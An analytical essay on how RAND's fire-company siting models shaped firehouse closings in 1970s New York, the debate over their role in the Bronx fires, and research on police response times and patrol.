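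Assigning 16 of the 20 companies to the busy district and 4 to the quiet one minimizes the total distance. Under the square-root law, each added company reduces distance by less than the one before, so eight times as many fires justify only four times as many companies. Each company in the busy district then handles 250 fires a year and each one in the quiet district handles 125, but the total distance does not measure this difference in workload.

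Now suppose that whenever a fire breaks out in the busy district, ten of its companies are already out on other calls, many of them false alarms. Only six are left to respond. Closing one there now adds about 187 fire-miles, four times as much as closing one in the quiet district, so the answer reverses. A real district would come close to having ten companies out only at its worst hours, but in this example the answer reverses as soon as two are usually out.

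The harm from closing the wrong company depends on how much each extra mile of travel raises the share of fires that become serious, which the analysts said was unknown. If the increase is five percentage points per mile, closing the busy district's company would lead to about nine additional serious fires a year, and closing the quiet district's company would lead to about two. If it is a quarter of a percentage point per mile, the difference between the two closings is about one serious fire every three years.

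RAND's analysts understood the problem of busy companies well. *The Relationship between Fire-Fighting Unit Availability and the Number of Units Dispatched* (Ignall and Urbach, 1975) measured how the number of units sent to an alarm depends on how many are free. The analysts left busy companies out of the siting model to keep it simple, and they had other models that included them.

### Total speed or equal speed

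Equalizing travel times across a city and minimizing their total are different objectives, and Thomas describes how they conflict. If a city minimizes its average travel time, most fire companies are stationed where most fires occur, and people in quiet areas may complain of inferior protection. If it equalizes travel times, help takes longer to reach the busy areas and the citywide average rises.

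Kenneth Rider's model, described in *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York City* (Rider, 1976), lets fire chiefs balance these aims by setting a number called the trade-off parameter. The program uses this number to divide the companies among the regions. A setting of 0 equalizes the regions' average travel times, 1 minimizes the citywide average, and values in between give a compromise. Values above 1 shift the balance toward equal workloads. If all 20 companies in the invented city are in their firehouses, a setting of 1 gives 16 to the busy district and 4 to the quiet one. A setting of 0 gives each district 10 and raises the average distance to a fire from 0.33 to 0.38 miles.

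Rider found that one setting of the model came close to New York's existing distribution of companies, so the department had apparently been striking a similar balance without writing it down. The model was also largely consistent with McKean's advice to lay out the options and let the client choose. Jersey City and Tacoma used it as well. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) warns that the model cannot evaluate specific locations in detail and is mainly meant for the first steps of a study.

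Managers could also give some regions more weight than others. But the program still measured protection by travel time, so a fire chief could choose between speed and equality without seeing an estimate of lives or property lost.

The choice of objective can also cancel out the correction for busy companies. Even with ten of its sixteen companies out, the busy district in the example has an average distance of 0.49 miles, compared with 0.6 miles in the quiet district. A planner who wants equal distances will therefore still take the company from the busy district. Correcting for busy companies helps that district only if the planner also considers how many fires it has.

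Ignall and colleagues published a more careful form of the equality rule. They looked for areas with good response times where the city could close a company and still leave times as good as in other regions "of the same hazard". This rule compares dangerous areas only with other dangerous areas, but among those, the one with the fastest service is still the natural place to cut.

### Why the neediest areas looked well served

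Thomson explains why this happens. When the fire department grew, it put new companies where there were many fires. The firehouses there were close together, so help arrived quickly. When the city later had to save money, officials looked for places with good response times and found the same neighborhoods. Response times were short there because the department had decided these areas needed more protection, but officials took the short times as a sign that the areas could manage with less.

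She tested this on two later rounds of cuts, using records of more than 21,000 serious building fires between 2002 and 2010. Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six companies in 2003, and in May 2011 the department listed 20 more for closure. Thomson mapped the 26 locations against fires, civilian casualties and medical calls, and found that 21 were in or right next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls (her conclusion says "at least 20"). In census tracts with more serious fires than average, 22 percent of residents lived in poverty, compared with 14 percent elsewhere.

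The map evidence suggests that response times influenced the cuts, but Thomson says New York had put many of its companies near its fires, so cuts chosen at random would often have landed there too. To show that response times mattered, she would have to compare the 21 out of 26 with the share of all the city's companies in or beside those areas. Good response times may have led to some cuts, but they cannot explain the whole 2011 list, because eight of its 20 companies were in council districts where help took longer to reach serious fires than the citywide average of 4 minutes and 1 second. Thomson doesn't estimate how many people the cuts harmed.

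Her criticism of averages is stronger. The department reported an average travel time of 3 minutes and 38 seconds for Engine 161 on Staten Island, but in the surrounding council district the wait exceeded four minutes for 63 percent of serious fires since 2002. A national guideline calls for an engine to arrive within four minutes of travel in 90 percent of cases, and none of the districts on the 2011 list came close.

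RAND's siting model still played a part in the 2003 closings. Green and Kolesar visited the department's planning office around that time and found that nobody who ran the model had a background in operations research. The model could no longer weight response times by how often each location had a fire. No one understood the old code well enough to restore that feature, so the staff adjusted the results by hand.

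An unweighted average counts an alarm box with one fire a year as much as a box with fifty. If both districts in the invented city have the same number of boxes, closing a company adds 0.01 miles to the average in the busy district and 0.09 in the quiet one. Even with ten companies out, closing one in the busy district adds only about 0.05 miles, so an unweighted model would always favor closing the company there. The staff's adjustments may have corrected much of this in practice. The fire commissioner told the City Council that three months of data after the closings had confirmed the model's predictions, but those predictions were about response times, so confirming them could not show whether response time was the right thing to measure.

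By 2011 the department was choosing companies from average response times and counts of their work, without RAND's more elaborate analysis. Thomson thinks the result was much the same as before.

### What the city gained

The Fire Project saved money. Ignall and colleagues estimated that the 1972 changes saved more than $5 million a year, when the department's operating budget was about $375 million. The project cost about $500,000 a year, less than the cost of a single fire company.

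Closing firehouses produced only part of the savings. In areas with many fires, the city also introduced "adaptive response", sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably less serious, which relieved exhausted crews in the Bronx and Brooklyn. The team also wrote a program that suggested which companies to move temporarily into empty firehouses during a large fire. Dispatchers used it many times a day when alarm rates were at their peak. On September 11, 2001, when about half of the city's companies went to the World Trade Center, chiefs used the program to help decide where to send several dozen others to cover the gaps.

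Other cities used the models too. RAND's *An Analysis of the Deployment of Fire-Fighting Resources in Denver, Colorado* describes a search for cheaper arrangements with about the same level of protection, which led to a long-term plan for five fewer companies. Chaiken (1977), in *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies*, followed six of the institute's models for 18 months. One model was acquired by no agencies and another by 39, and over half of the agencies that acquired a model used it. MTAS, an advisory service for Tennessee towns, reports in *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus* that the insurance rating organization ISO still uses the travel-time equation.

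The analysts also won three awards: the Lanchester Prize, second prize in a competition for practical management science, and a NATO prize for systems science. The paper that won the Lanchester Prize was about relocating fire companies during large fires. The journal *Management Science* had rejected it, and one referee complained that it contained "not a single lemma or theorem". The team was clearly trying to solve the department's problems, even when this made the work harder to publish.

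The prizes and the savings don't show whether people were as safe as before. Ignall and colleagues also claimed a more equitable distribution of fire companies, but they used response times to judge which areas were well protected, and fire losses can rise even under a plan with good response times.

The analysts would have preferred to change the staffing, because New York kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock even though fires and false alarms both rose sharply in the evening. They worked out several ways of matching crews to alarms, but the firefighters' union defeated them all. When the mayor's office asked for further cuts, those plans were no longer realistic, because of city politics more than the models, and the analysts had to look for the closings that would do the least damage.

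### Defense habits and convenient measures

Some of what the project took from military work held up well. Antisubmarine research inspired the search for a simple law, but the square-root law is geometric, and the team took its constants from New York's streets and tested it on fire engines before relying on it. The simulation let the analysts try out policies without endangering anyone, which is as useful for fires as for wars.

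Response time is harder to trace to defense. It appealed to people with no connection to RAND because it is easy to record and explain. Thomas describes a competing computer package by Public Technology, Inc., that also centered on response time, and reports that Fairfax County, Virginia, used a five-minute standard. New York's department relied on the measure in 2011 without RAND's help. Any organization that needs a measurement for every alarm is likely to adopt a similar one.

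The assumption that companies are always available at their firehouses also predated the project. *An Algorithm for the Initial Dispatch of Fire Companies* (Ignall, Carter and Rider, 1982) attributes it to the fire service's traditional dispatching rules and notes that these rules worked badly in the parts of large cities with high alarm rates. The assumption was a reasonable simplification in most places. Green and Kolesar write that the random unavailability of companies was a serious problem only in New York's most stressed neighborhoods.

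This suggests that a transfer could have gone wrong, but between cities rather than from military to civilian use. The Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for the siting model, and the first cities to use it included Yonkers, Trenton, Denver and Wilmington. New York then used it to choose which fire companies to close, in a city where some were out almost constantly. A model that didn't account for companies being busy could be accurate enough in Yonkers but misleading in the South Bronx.

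The strongest argument that a fault came from defense work concerns the client. RAND was used to advising the Air Force, which could order its own units to carry out a plan. In New York it worked for the mayor and hoped that the city's departments would cooperate. Some department officials saw the researchers as spies for City Hall, and after several years RAND's New York institute realized that it had no constituency outside the mayor's office. The Fire Project did better than most because the fire chief regarded the analysts as allies. But residents, rather than the chief or the mayor, would have to wait longer for an engine after a firehouse closed.

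Residents could not reject a plan the way the Air Force had rejected RAND's turboprop bomber. They and the firefighters' union challenged the closings in court, where they had to dispute analysis that the city had paid for and understood better than they did. They lost, and Green and Kolesar cite the strength of that analysis as one of the reasons.

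## How far the models explain the burning of the Bronx

Between 1970 and 1981 the Bronx lost around 100,000 homes, about one in five, to abandonment and arson, according to Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of a recent history. Many people blame RAND's models and the fire company closures that the city made using them. The accusation combines four claims: that the models determined which companies closed, that the mayor's office demanded the cuts, that the cuts made fire losses worse, and that the cuts caused the whole wave of fires. Someone could accept the first two and still doubt the last.

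### The case against the closings

The most persistent critics are Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two epidemiologists who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973. Their *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from a 1998 book, argues that by 1968 fire was spreading through poor neighborhoods like a contagious disease. The number of fires and the area they covered were growing together, and abandoned buildings spread in much the same way.

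Under pressure from the fire unions, the city opened 16 extra companies in these neighborhoods in 1968. Most were "second sections", which shared a firehouse with an overworked company. Charles Kirby, a fire chief in the South Bronx, wrote in 1970 that the added companies would help absorb much of the expected rise in fires, but that only better housing and sanitation could address the causes. The city began removing companies in 1972. In 1975, Thomson reports, it also cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five.

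The Wallaces don't need to show that RAND's models started the first fires, because a small change can matter a great deal in an epidemic. The outbreak fades if every 100 serious fires lead to 95 more, but spreads if they lead to 105. Losing a few fire companies could in principle make that difference.

Their evidence is partly geographic. By Thomson's count, 27 of the 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975 were in the areas that most needed protection. The Wallaces also reported in 1980 that nearly every measure of firefighting effectiveness had become much worse after the cuts. *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (Wallace and Wallace, 1983) studied an outbreak in Bushwick, Brooklyn, from 1976 to 1978 and found it patchy in time and place, like a parasite infestation. This pattern can show that fires are contagious but not that the cuts began the epidemic, which the paper treats as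 known.

The Wallaces also criticize RAND's data. Of the 15 units whose runs RAND's analysts timed, 11 were in Manhattan below 14th Street and none was an engine company. The Wallaces quote a memo from 1972 or 1973 in which RAND's Edward Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth. Ignall proposed comparing property damage with response distance, but warned that a naive estimate could be badly wrong, because local conditions affect how fast a unit travels and a unit is not always in its firehouse when an alarm comes in. The Wallaces take the memo as proof that RAND's staff knew their work was unethical. It reads more like an analyst trying to answer an open question, though the city did start closing companies before anyone had answered it.

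The journalist Joe Flood brought the charge to a wider public in 2010 with his book *The Fires*. The description by its publisher, Penguin Random House, attributes the displacement of more than 600,000 people to the intentional withdrawal of fire protection from poor neighborhoods, guided by RAND's models. Flood also blames Fire Chief John O'Hagan, who supposedly sacrificed these neighborhoods to please mayors and the real estate industry and to punish his enemies. Flood relies heavily on interviews with firefighters and union officials, and on workload figures. Engine 46 in the Bronx, for example, fought 40 percent more fires in the year it lost its second section, and the increase reached 90 percent over the next five years.

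The most detailed reply to Flood is *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, in which O'Hagan's daughter, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, goes through the book page by page using census tables, court files and the department's annual reports. She is not a neutral source, but much of her evidence is easy to check. Flood writes that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980, a claim that New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* repeats without naming the tract. Wolfe shows that the census counted 836 housing units there in 1970, not buildings, and 1,009 units in 1980. But by her own count, 38 other Bronx tracts, notably in the South Bronx, did lose at least half of their housing units in that decade.

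### Counting the closings

The two sides do not agree on how many companies the city closed, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Years | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | 1972–75 | 35 companies cut |
| Flood, according to Wolfe | 1970s | 34 of the city's busiest units closed |
| Green and Kolesar | to 1978 | 24 locations closed, 10 companies permanently disbanded |
| Wolfe | 1965–77 | 28 companies disbanded, 23 opened |

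The city disbanded some fire companies and moved others to different firehouses. In November 1972, it disbanded six and moved seven, so 13 places lost a company. It disbanded eight more in December 1974. In July 1975 it closed 21, but reopened 14 of them two days later and the other seven after two more weeks. It then disbanded seven that November. Leaving out the brief July closings, the city disbanded 21 companies and moved seven. The total of 28 places that lost a company is fairly close to Green and Kolesar's 24, but the 21 disbanded companies far exceed their count of ten permanent losses. The city later reopened some companies, which may explain part of the gap.

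Flood concentrates on 12 second sections. Wolfe replies that the city disbanded only seven of these and moved or reorganized the other five, including one that stayed at the same address as a new ladder company. Flood also lists one company twice, because the second section of Engine 46 became the second section of Engine 88 in 1969 and then Engine 72 in 1972. Although the city moved this company rather than closing it, the people who lived near Engine 88 still lost it, because Engine 72 went to Throgs Neck, a part of the Bronx with few fires, more than a mile away.

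By Wolfe's count, the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. (Her openings by borough add up to 21, not 23.) This is good evidence against the claim that the city steadily stripped the Bronx of fire protection, but weaker evidence against the Wallaces' argument, because the count starts before the expansion of the late 1960s and those gains hide later cuts. In 1974 the city disbanded three second sections in the Bronx. The count also leaves out special units. The department opened 25 of these and disbanded 45, including the tactical control units, which were extra crews that worked during the busiest hours.

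In the federal court decision *Maye v. Lindsay*, Stewart (1972) reports that Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant together had 72 engine companies before the November 1972 changes and would have 67 afterward, a loss of 7 percent. The city as a whole disbanded less than 2 percent of its companies. The figures leave out ladder companies, and the Bronx gained one that month. The cuts were small, but they fell disproportionately on the places with the most fires.

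### Who chose, and who demanded the cuts

O'Hagan, by then fire commissioner, described under oath how the department selected the eight companies it closed in December 1974. Judge Cannella (1974) quotes his testimony at length. The department divided the city into 21 regions and grouped them into seven types by fire hazard. It then used RAND's allocation model to identify the regions where help arrived faster than in others of the same type. Within those regions, officials picked companies after calculating how each closing would affect distances, response times and workloads.

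The first claim is therefore largely true for 1974, in the sense that officials chose the companies within regions selected by the model. The Wallaces go further, calling the allocation model the sole basis for the cuts of both 1972 and 1974. But RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* says that recent changes "were based partially on this analysis". Wolfe adds that RAND's analysts were not present when the department made its decisions.

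Second sections were an obvious target under this procedure, because removing one of two companies that share a firehouse doesn't change the distance to the nearest firehouse. But the city had added the second company because the first was out so much of the time. Wolfe presents the unchanged distance as a sensible reason for choosing second sections, and cites testimony that the department adjusted distances for how often companies were available. It is hard to tell whether the adjustment was large enough without the department's calculations.

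Flood also claims that O'Hagan manipulated the models to protect neighborhoods with political influence. Flood's evidence includes a former aide's recollection that O'Hagan would order another run when he didn't like a result. Wolfe answers that analysts always run simulations repeatedly with different settings. She also points out that the city closed Engine 267 in Queens in 1972 over a state assemblyman's objections. One such case doesn't rule out favoritism, but proving it would require naming a company that the models selected for closing and O'Hagan saved, which Wolfe says Flood never does.

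The evidence that the mayor's office demanded cuts is strong for 1974 and 1975. Cannella notes that nobody disputed the budget crisis, and Wolfe cites press reports that O'Hagan persuaded Mayor Abraham Beame to accept eight closings instead of twelve. The evidence for 1972 is more mixed. Robert Lowery, the fire commissioner at the time, told the court that the changes were meant to equalize and improve protection, and the Wallaces stress that the city made most of the cuts before its fiscal crisis. But the mayor had frozen hiring throughout the city government in 1971. The department's budget kept growing, but Rider and Jacobs (1975), in *An Analysis of New York City Fire Department Expenditures*, attribute the rising costs mainly to pay increases, so a growing budget could still leave less money for fire companies.

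The Wallaces also believe that the city wanted to drive poor people out. They quote a 1969 city plan to turn much of the South Bronx over to industry, and the housing administrator Roger Starr, who in 1976 proposed "planned shrinkage", or concentrating service cuts in declining neighborhoods. Starr made his proposal after the main fire company closings. The 1969 plan predates them and shows that officials saw an opportunity in emptying buildings, but nothing in it concerns fire companies. Cannella writes that even the plaintiffs in the 1974 case did not accuse the city of bad faith.

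In both cases the judges refused to stop the closings before a trial, and Wolfe reports that the plaintiffs later dropped the suits, so no court decided after a full trial whether the closings were discriminatory. But Cannella did conclude that the department had relied only on neutral data, and he called the location of the closings "a fortuitous circumstance". The location was less accidental than that, because a search for short response times tends to lead to the neighborhoods with the most fires.

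### Whether the cuts made losses worse

Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) answered the Wallaces for the RAND side in *Management Science*. In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, they complain that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years, and that the article the Wallaces were supposedly discussing barely mentioned New York. All four men had worked on RAND's emergency service research, so they were defending their own work. Their complaints are irrelevant if the allegations were true. Wolfe cites a more relevant point from the reply, that the Wallaces' work had projected 340 civilian fire deaths for 1976, but 289 people died.

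Wolfe's main evidence is also about deaths. They peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had more firefighters than ever and the first closings were still two years away. In 1975, when the number of fires peaked and the force had shrunk by about a fifth, 245 people died. If the cuts had been a disaster for public safety, one would expect more deaths in 1975 than in 1970.

Deaths are a poor guide to the destruction of housing, though. Wolfe also cites figures showing that deaths per building fire fell from 0.0061 in 1958–71 to 0.0054 in 1972–78. But vacant buildings' share of building fires rose from 14 percent in 1969 to 23 percent, under a slightly broader definition, in 1976, and few people die in such fires. In 1970 the city's 7,024 fires in vacant buildings killed three people. The shift toward vacant buildings alone would reduce deaths per fire by about 10 percent, which is most of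 the decline. The decline is therefore weak evidence that firefighting got better, though the shift doesn't show that it got worse.

Flood's workload figures have a similar weakness. They count every fire a company fought, and of the 32,123 fires in the Bronx in 1969, 14,435 were rubbish fires. A company that loses its partner will go to more fires, but the increase doesn't measure how much more of the neighborhood burned.

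The two sides also disagree about whether second sections had helped much. The city created the first one, Engine 85, in 1967 to relieve Engine 82. A year later, the two companies were the busiest engine companies in New York. RAND attributed this to dispatchers sending three engines to an alarm whenever three were free, so that the new company mostly provided an unneeded second or third engine at trash fires and false alarms. Flood objects that RAND overlooked the real fires Engine 85 fought. Both could be right, because a company can be unneeded on most of its trips and still make a large difference at a burning tenement.

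The most direct evidence that the cuts did some harm is RAND's own finding that fires were more often serious on arrival when the first company had farther to travel. But RAND measured only distance, using fires from before the closings. Losing a second section would mostly do harm in other ways, by leaving no company available when the next alarm comes or no second company to help the first. Smaller crews would do harm at any distance, but RAND's location models were not designed to set crew sizes. Wolfe reports that during the fiscal crisis the department's workforce fell by 19 percent and its number of companies by only 7 percent, so any extra damage may have come more from the loss of firefighters than from the choice of firehouses.

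The cuts probably made losses worse, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. To get one, a researcher would need records of individual building fires from about 1968 to 1978 that show when each company arrived and with how many firefighters. The records would also need to include the type of building, whether it was vacant, and how much had burned when help arrived and when the fire was out. The researcher could then compare areas that lost a company with similar areas that kept theirs, before and after each round of closings.

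An even better test might compare fires in the same area at the same time of day when the nearest company was in its firehouse with those when it was out. If fires did far more damage when the company was out, closing it permanently would probably have increased damage too. According to Wolfe, RAND had data on every alarm response since 1962, so at least some of the data for this test once existed. Good records of damage are harder to find. Thomson obtained five years of insurance payouts for the department in a project that began in 2008, but the department never published them.

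### What set off the wave

The number of alarms rose 96 percent between 1963 and 1968, before RAND had built any of its fire models. Many of those alarms were false, so the increase doesn't measure the growth in fires, but the Wallaces themselves date the start of the contagion to 1968. The closings of 1972 came after it had begun, so at most they made it larger or longer.

The historian Bench Ansfield offers a different explanation in *Born in Flames* (2025). After the urban uprisings of the 1960s, insurers threatened to leave the cities, and in 1968 Congress created FAIR plans (Fair Access to Insurance Requirements) to keep them there. Under these plans a landlord could insure a building for far more than its market price. Metropolitics retells Ansfield's account of Carmine Lanni, who bought a Bronx building for $5,000 and insured it for about 50 times as much. In 1976 Lanni hired a handyman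 to burn it with 17 families inside, but the handyman botched the job.

The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* quotes Ansfield's verdict that the evidence against landlords is "unequivocal". It also cites a study, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, suggesting that FAIR plans caused 13,000 extra fires in New York state in a single year. New York City had 56,810 building fires in 1976, so even if all the extra fires had happened in the city that year, they would have been less than a quarter of the total. Their share of the destruction may have been much larger, because someone who burns a building for the insurance wants to ruin it.

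Nobody knows how many of the fires were arson. Ansfield reports 13,752 verified arsons in buildings in 1976, about a quarter of all building fires. But Wolfe cites a fire chief who said in 1977 that investigators had confirmed only 3,600 to 4,600 arsons a year since 1972, or roughly 6 to 8 percent. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing. The chief thought the true share was between 25 and 40 percent, and that marshals would confirm this if they could investigate every fire. Flood, who puts arson at under 7 percent, may be counting only confirmed cases.

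Ansfield's best evidence is the buildings that did not burn. Public housing in the Bronx was almost untouched, although the same fire department protected it. Its construction may partly explain this. The private buildings that the city took over for unpaid taxes in the late 1970s are a better comparison. They also largely escaped fire, and the city had no insurance money to gain from burning them.

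In Metropolitics's account of the book, the fire service cut that mattered was to the marshals who investigated arson. The city reduced them to just 35 in the 1975 fiscal crisis, a decision unrelated to RAND's models, and this made it easier for landlords to get away with arson.

Wolfe's figures from the department's annual reports help to show what kind of building was burning in the Bronx.

| Year | All building fires | Vacant or partly vacant and run-down | Other buildings |
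|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 10,937 | 1,885 | 9,052 |
| 1975 | 13,738 | 4,130 | 9,608 |
| 1976 | 13,996 | 4,613 | 9,383 |
| 1977 | 12,120 | 3,473 | 8,647 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the increase between 1969 and 1976 was in vacant or run-down buildings, though this overstates the shift somewhat because the 1969 figure includes only vacant buildings. The closings could let fires grow by delaying fire engines, but they could add to the number of fires only indirectly, by leaving more gutted buildings that would burn again. The table is compatible with this process, which the Wallaces describe, but it is just as compatible with landlords abandoning their buildings or setting fire to them.

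The end of the wave of fires fits Ansfield's explanation better. *The Bronx Still Burns*, in Dissent, describes how arson declined after 1977, when the city investigated and prosecuted more cases, a new state law let local governments collect unpaid taxes from insurance payouts, and the state's insurance pool began to vet properties more strictly. Building fires in the Bronx fell by 28 percent between 1976 and 1978. According to the Wallaces, the city never reopened the fire companies it had closed in 1972 and 1974. If those closings had been the main cause, fires should not have dropped so quickly while the companies stayed closed. But other changes may also have contributed to the drop, because by then the city had rehired most of the firefighters it laid off in 1975, and the South Bronx had fewer buildings left to burn.

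## Police response times and crime forecasts put to the test

New York's fire analysts assumed that faster arrival would save lives, and the city closed firehouses before anyone had measured whether it did. Police departments similarly assumed that faster arrival would lead to more arrests, and in the 1970s researchers tested this by riding in patrol cars and interviewing callers.

Defense analysts had helped make the assumption respectable. In 1965 President Johnson set up a commission on crime, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that did research for the Pentagon, ran its science and technology task force. Alfred Blumstein, an operations researcher, directed the work. The institute's *Task Force Report* (1967) notes that more than 200,000 scientists and engineers were working on military problems and only a handful on crime. It argues from military experience that scientists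 and criminal justice officials could work together productively. The staff did most of the work in the summer and fall of 1966 and admitted that they had known little about criminal justice beforehand.

### From less crime to faster dispatching

Blumstein's team started with the broad goal of reducing crime and looked for something a city could buy to help achieve it. The team reasoned that the police can deter crime by making arrest more likely, and that patrol officers make most of the arrests. Because arrests seemed to depend on how fast officers arrived, the team concluded that the police should arrive faster and that computerizing the dispatch center was the cheapest way to do that. The team labeled the early steps as assumptions and called the support for each step very preliminary.

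The evidence about speed came from Los Angeles police records for January 1966, which covered 1,905 crimes in two of the city's 15 field divisions. After receiving an emergency call, the police took an average of 4.1 minutes to arrive in cases that led to an arrest and 6.3 minutes in cases that stayed unsolved. When they arrived within about a minute, 62 percent of cases ended in an arrest.

The team warned that this was only a correlation, and that officers might have driven faster to incidents where they already expected to catch someone. The same records contained a much stronger predictor. The police solved 86 percent of the cases in which the crime report named a suspect and 12 percent of the others. (Some of this is circular, because officers sometimes wrote the report after arresting the suspect.)

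The team then worked out how an imaginary city of about 500,000 people could buy the largest reduction in response time per dollar.

| Addition | Seconds saved per call | Cost per year | Seconds saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computerized dispatching | 90 | $200,000 | 119 |
| Third telephone clerk | 7.2 | $35,000 | 72 |
| Automatic car locator | 18 | $100,000 | 48 |
| One more patrol car | 4 | $50,000 | 21 |

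The last column is the seconds saved per call, times the number of calls, divided by the cost. With 264,000 calls a year, for example, the computer would save almost 24 million seconds for $200,000.

This calculation treats every second as equally valuable, whether the caller is watching a burglar or reporting a car that disappeared overnight. In the Los Angeles sample, 77 percent of radio calls were neither emergencies nor urgent. The objective had become saving seconds, and the only reason to think this would lead to more arrests was a correlation that the team didn't fully trust.

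Police departments were less cautious. According to the Vera Institute, they began to treat response time as a measure of efficiency and productivity, expecting faster responses to go with more arrests and more satisfied citizens. Police chiefs also used it to justify hiring officers and buying faster cars and communications equipment. When federal research staff looked for evidence in the early 1970s, they found only one preliminary study, by Herbert Isaacs, who had been a consultant to Blumstein's task force. The National Institute of Justice's *Response Time Analysis* (1980) notes that Isaacs had stressed the limits of the data and asked for more research before anyone inferred a cause.

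RAND's New York institute later built the measure into software. Its Patrol Car Allocation Model divided officers among precincts and shifts and estimated how long callers would wait, how long cars would travel and how often a patrol would pass. Green and Kolesar write that RAND distributed it to more than 40 American police departments. The measure of how often a patrol passes rests on another old assumption, that police cars driving around prevent crime.

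### Kansas City takes away the patrols

Blumstein's team had doubts about routine patrol. They estimated that an officer in Los Angeles would get a chance to discover a burglary in progress at most once every three months, and a street robbery once every 14 years. Patrols might still deter crime without catching anyone, but no police chief knew how much crime they prevented. The team suggested that departments vary their patrols under controlled conditions and measure the effect.

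Kansas City, Missouri, tested police patrols from October 1972 to September 1973, after some of its officers had questioned whether patrolling worked. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes how the researchers divided 15 police beats, with about 148,000 residents, into five groups of three similar beats. In each group, one beat kept its usual single patrol car, one got two to three times the usual patrol, and one got no patrols, with officers entering only to answer calls.

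The researchers counted reported crimes and also surveyed residents and businesses, so they didn't depend entirely on police records. They found no significant differences between the kinds of beat in burglary, car theft, robbery or vandalism. Residents were no more afraid in one kind than in another, and the police took about as long to arrive. Officers had about 60 percent of their time free for patrol and other work they chose, so the department could apparently use much of that time differently without making anyone less safe.

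Kelling and colleagues cautioned that their findings did not justify having fewer officers. Police cars still answered calls in the beats without patrols, often enough that a burglar might not have noticed the change. The experiment also had only five beats of each kind, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The experiment probably missed a small effect, though for almost fifty years many people took its finding of "no significant difference" to mean "no effect". Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, found the original crime data and compared the beats with extra patrols to those with normal patrols. They left out the beats without patrols, because critics had objected that officers broke the rules there, and grouped crimes into broad categories to make small effects easier to detect. The results were not clear-cut, but they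 suggested a modest reduction in crime, about half as large as studies have found when police concentrate on small areas with a lot of crime.

### Six minutes before the call

The Kansas City police then studied response time. For the department's *Response Time Analysis* (1977), civilian observers rode with officers from March 1975 to January 1976 and timed them with digital watches. Other staff timed the dispatchers from tape recordings, and interviewers asked victims and callers when they discovered the crime and when they phoned. The observers worked mainly in areas with high rates of robbery and assault. A later synopsis, also titled *Response Time Analysis*, reports a full sample of 7,101 calls, of which 949 concerned serious crimes such as robbery, burglary and theft.

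Earlier studies had mostly started the clock when the police answered the phone. The Kansas City team started it when the victim was free to call, or when someone discovered the crime. For serious crimes, the median times were:

- 6 minutes 17 seconds for the citizen to report the crime
- 2 minutes 50 seconds for the dispatcher to send a car
- 5 minutes 34 seconds for the officer to travel and begin investigating

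The first figure is probably too low, because the team used the shortest estimate when a caller's answers were inconsistent. Blumstein's team had included a delay before the public could reach the police, but set it at 96 seconds and treated it as depending on the number of street callboxes in a city.

The caller's delay matters so much because the police can save time only after the call, when it is least likely to help. Suppose a burglar leaves a house at 9:00, a neighbor who saw him phones at 9:06, and the police arrive at 9:14. If the city buys a computer that cuts two minutes from the response, they arrive at 9:12, and the burglar has had 12 minutes to get away instead of 14. If the neighbor had phoned at once, the same two minutes might have brought the police to the house while the burglar was still on the street.

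People discovered about 62 percent of the serious crimes only after they had happened, when even a prompt call would have come too late. For these crimes, the team found no relation between response time and arrests. When a victim or witness was present during the crime, a fast response did help, but how soon the citizen called mattered more than how fast the police drove.

The police made an arrest at the scene in 113 of the 949 cases. The team set aside arrests that did not depend on speed, for example because a store guard was already holding a shoplifter or the victim knew who the attacker was. That left 35 cases, or 3.7 percent of the serious crimes. Only one of the 35 was among the 582 crimes that citizens discovered afterward.

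Citizens' satisfaction depended more on how quickly they had expected the police to arrive, and how quickly they thought the police had arrived, than on the actual response time. In the injury cases, response time had no apparent effect on how long victims stayed in the hospital.

Many police chiefs thought the findings applied only to Kansas City, so the National Institute of Justice paid for a replication. Spelman and Brown (1981), in *Calling the Police*, repeated the part of the study about citizens' delays in calling, using 4,095 incidents collected in Jacksonville, Peoria, Rochester and San Diego between April and December 1979. They again found that people often called too late for the police to catch anyone.

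In their prologue to the National Institute of Justice's reissue of *Calling the Police* (1984), the police chiefs of the four cities accept that even if everyone called immediately and the police always came quickly, the fast response would lead to an arrest in only 5 or 6 percent of serious crimes. They had hoped for a different result. Finding a phone and a number also delayed calls less than people's choice to wait did, so the 911 emergency number helped less than the chiefs had expected. The reissue recommends that the police set priorities as a hospital emergency room does, and hurry to the calls where speed could make a difference.

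These studies left open the possibility that speed sometimes matters. *Relationship of Response Delays and Arrest Rates* (Clawson and Chang, 1977) again found more arrests at the scene when the police came faster, but could not show that speed was the cause. *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates* (Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2018) provided better evidence. It compared neighboring places on opposite sides of a police boundary in Greater Manchester, England, where officers came from stations at different distances. It estimated that a 10 percent longer response reduced the chance of solving a crime by 4.7 percentage points, a large effect.

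One possible reason for the disagreement is that victims and witnesses in Manchester were more likely to name a suspect if the police came quickly. The Kansas City team had excluded arrests in which someone named the suspect, so their figure of 35 cases would miss this benefit. They checked separately whether officers found witnesses, and travel time generally made little difference to this. But the Manchester comparison is better at separating cause from correlation, and I would give it more weight for a modern city, where nearly everyone carries a phone.

 

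Response time is also a better proxy for a fire department than for the police, because a fire keeps getting worse until the engine arrives, whereas a burglar has usually left by the time the police get there.

### An earthquake model for burglary

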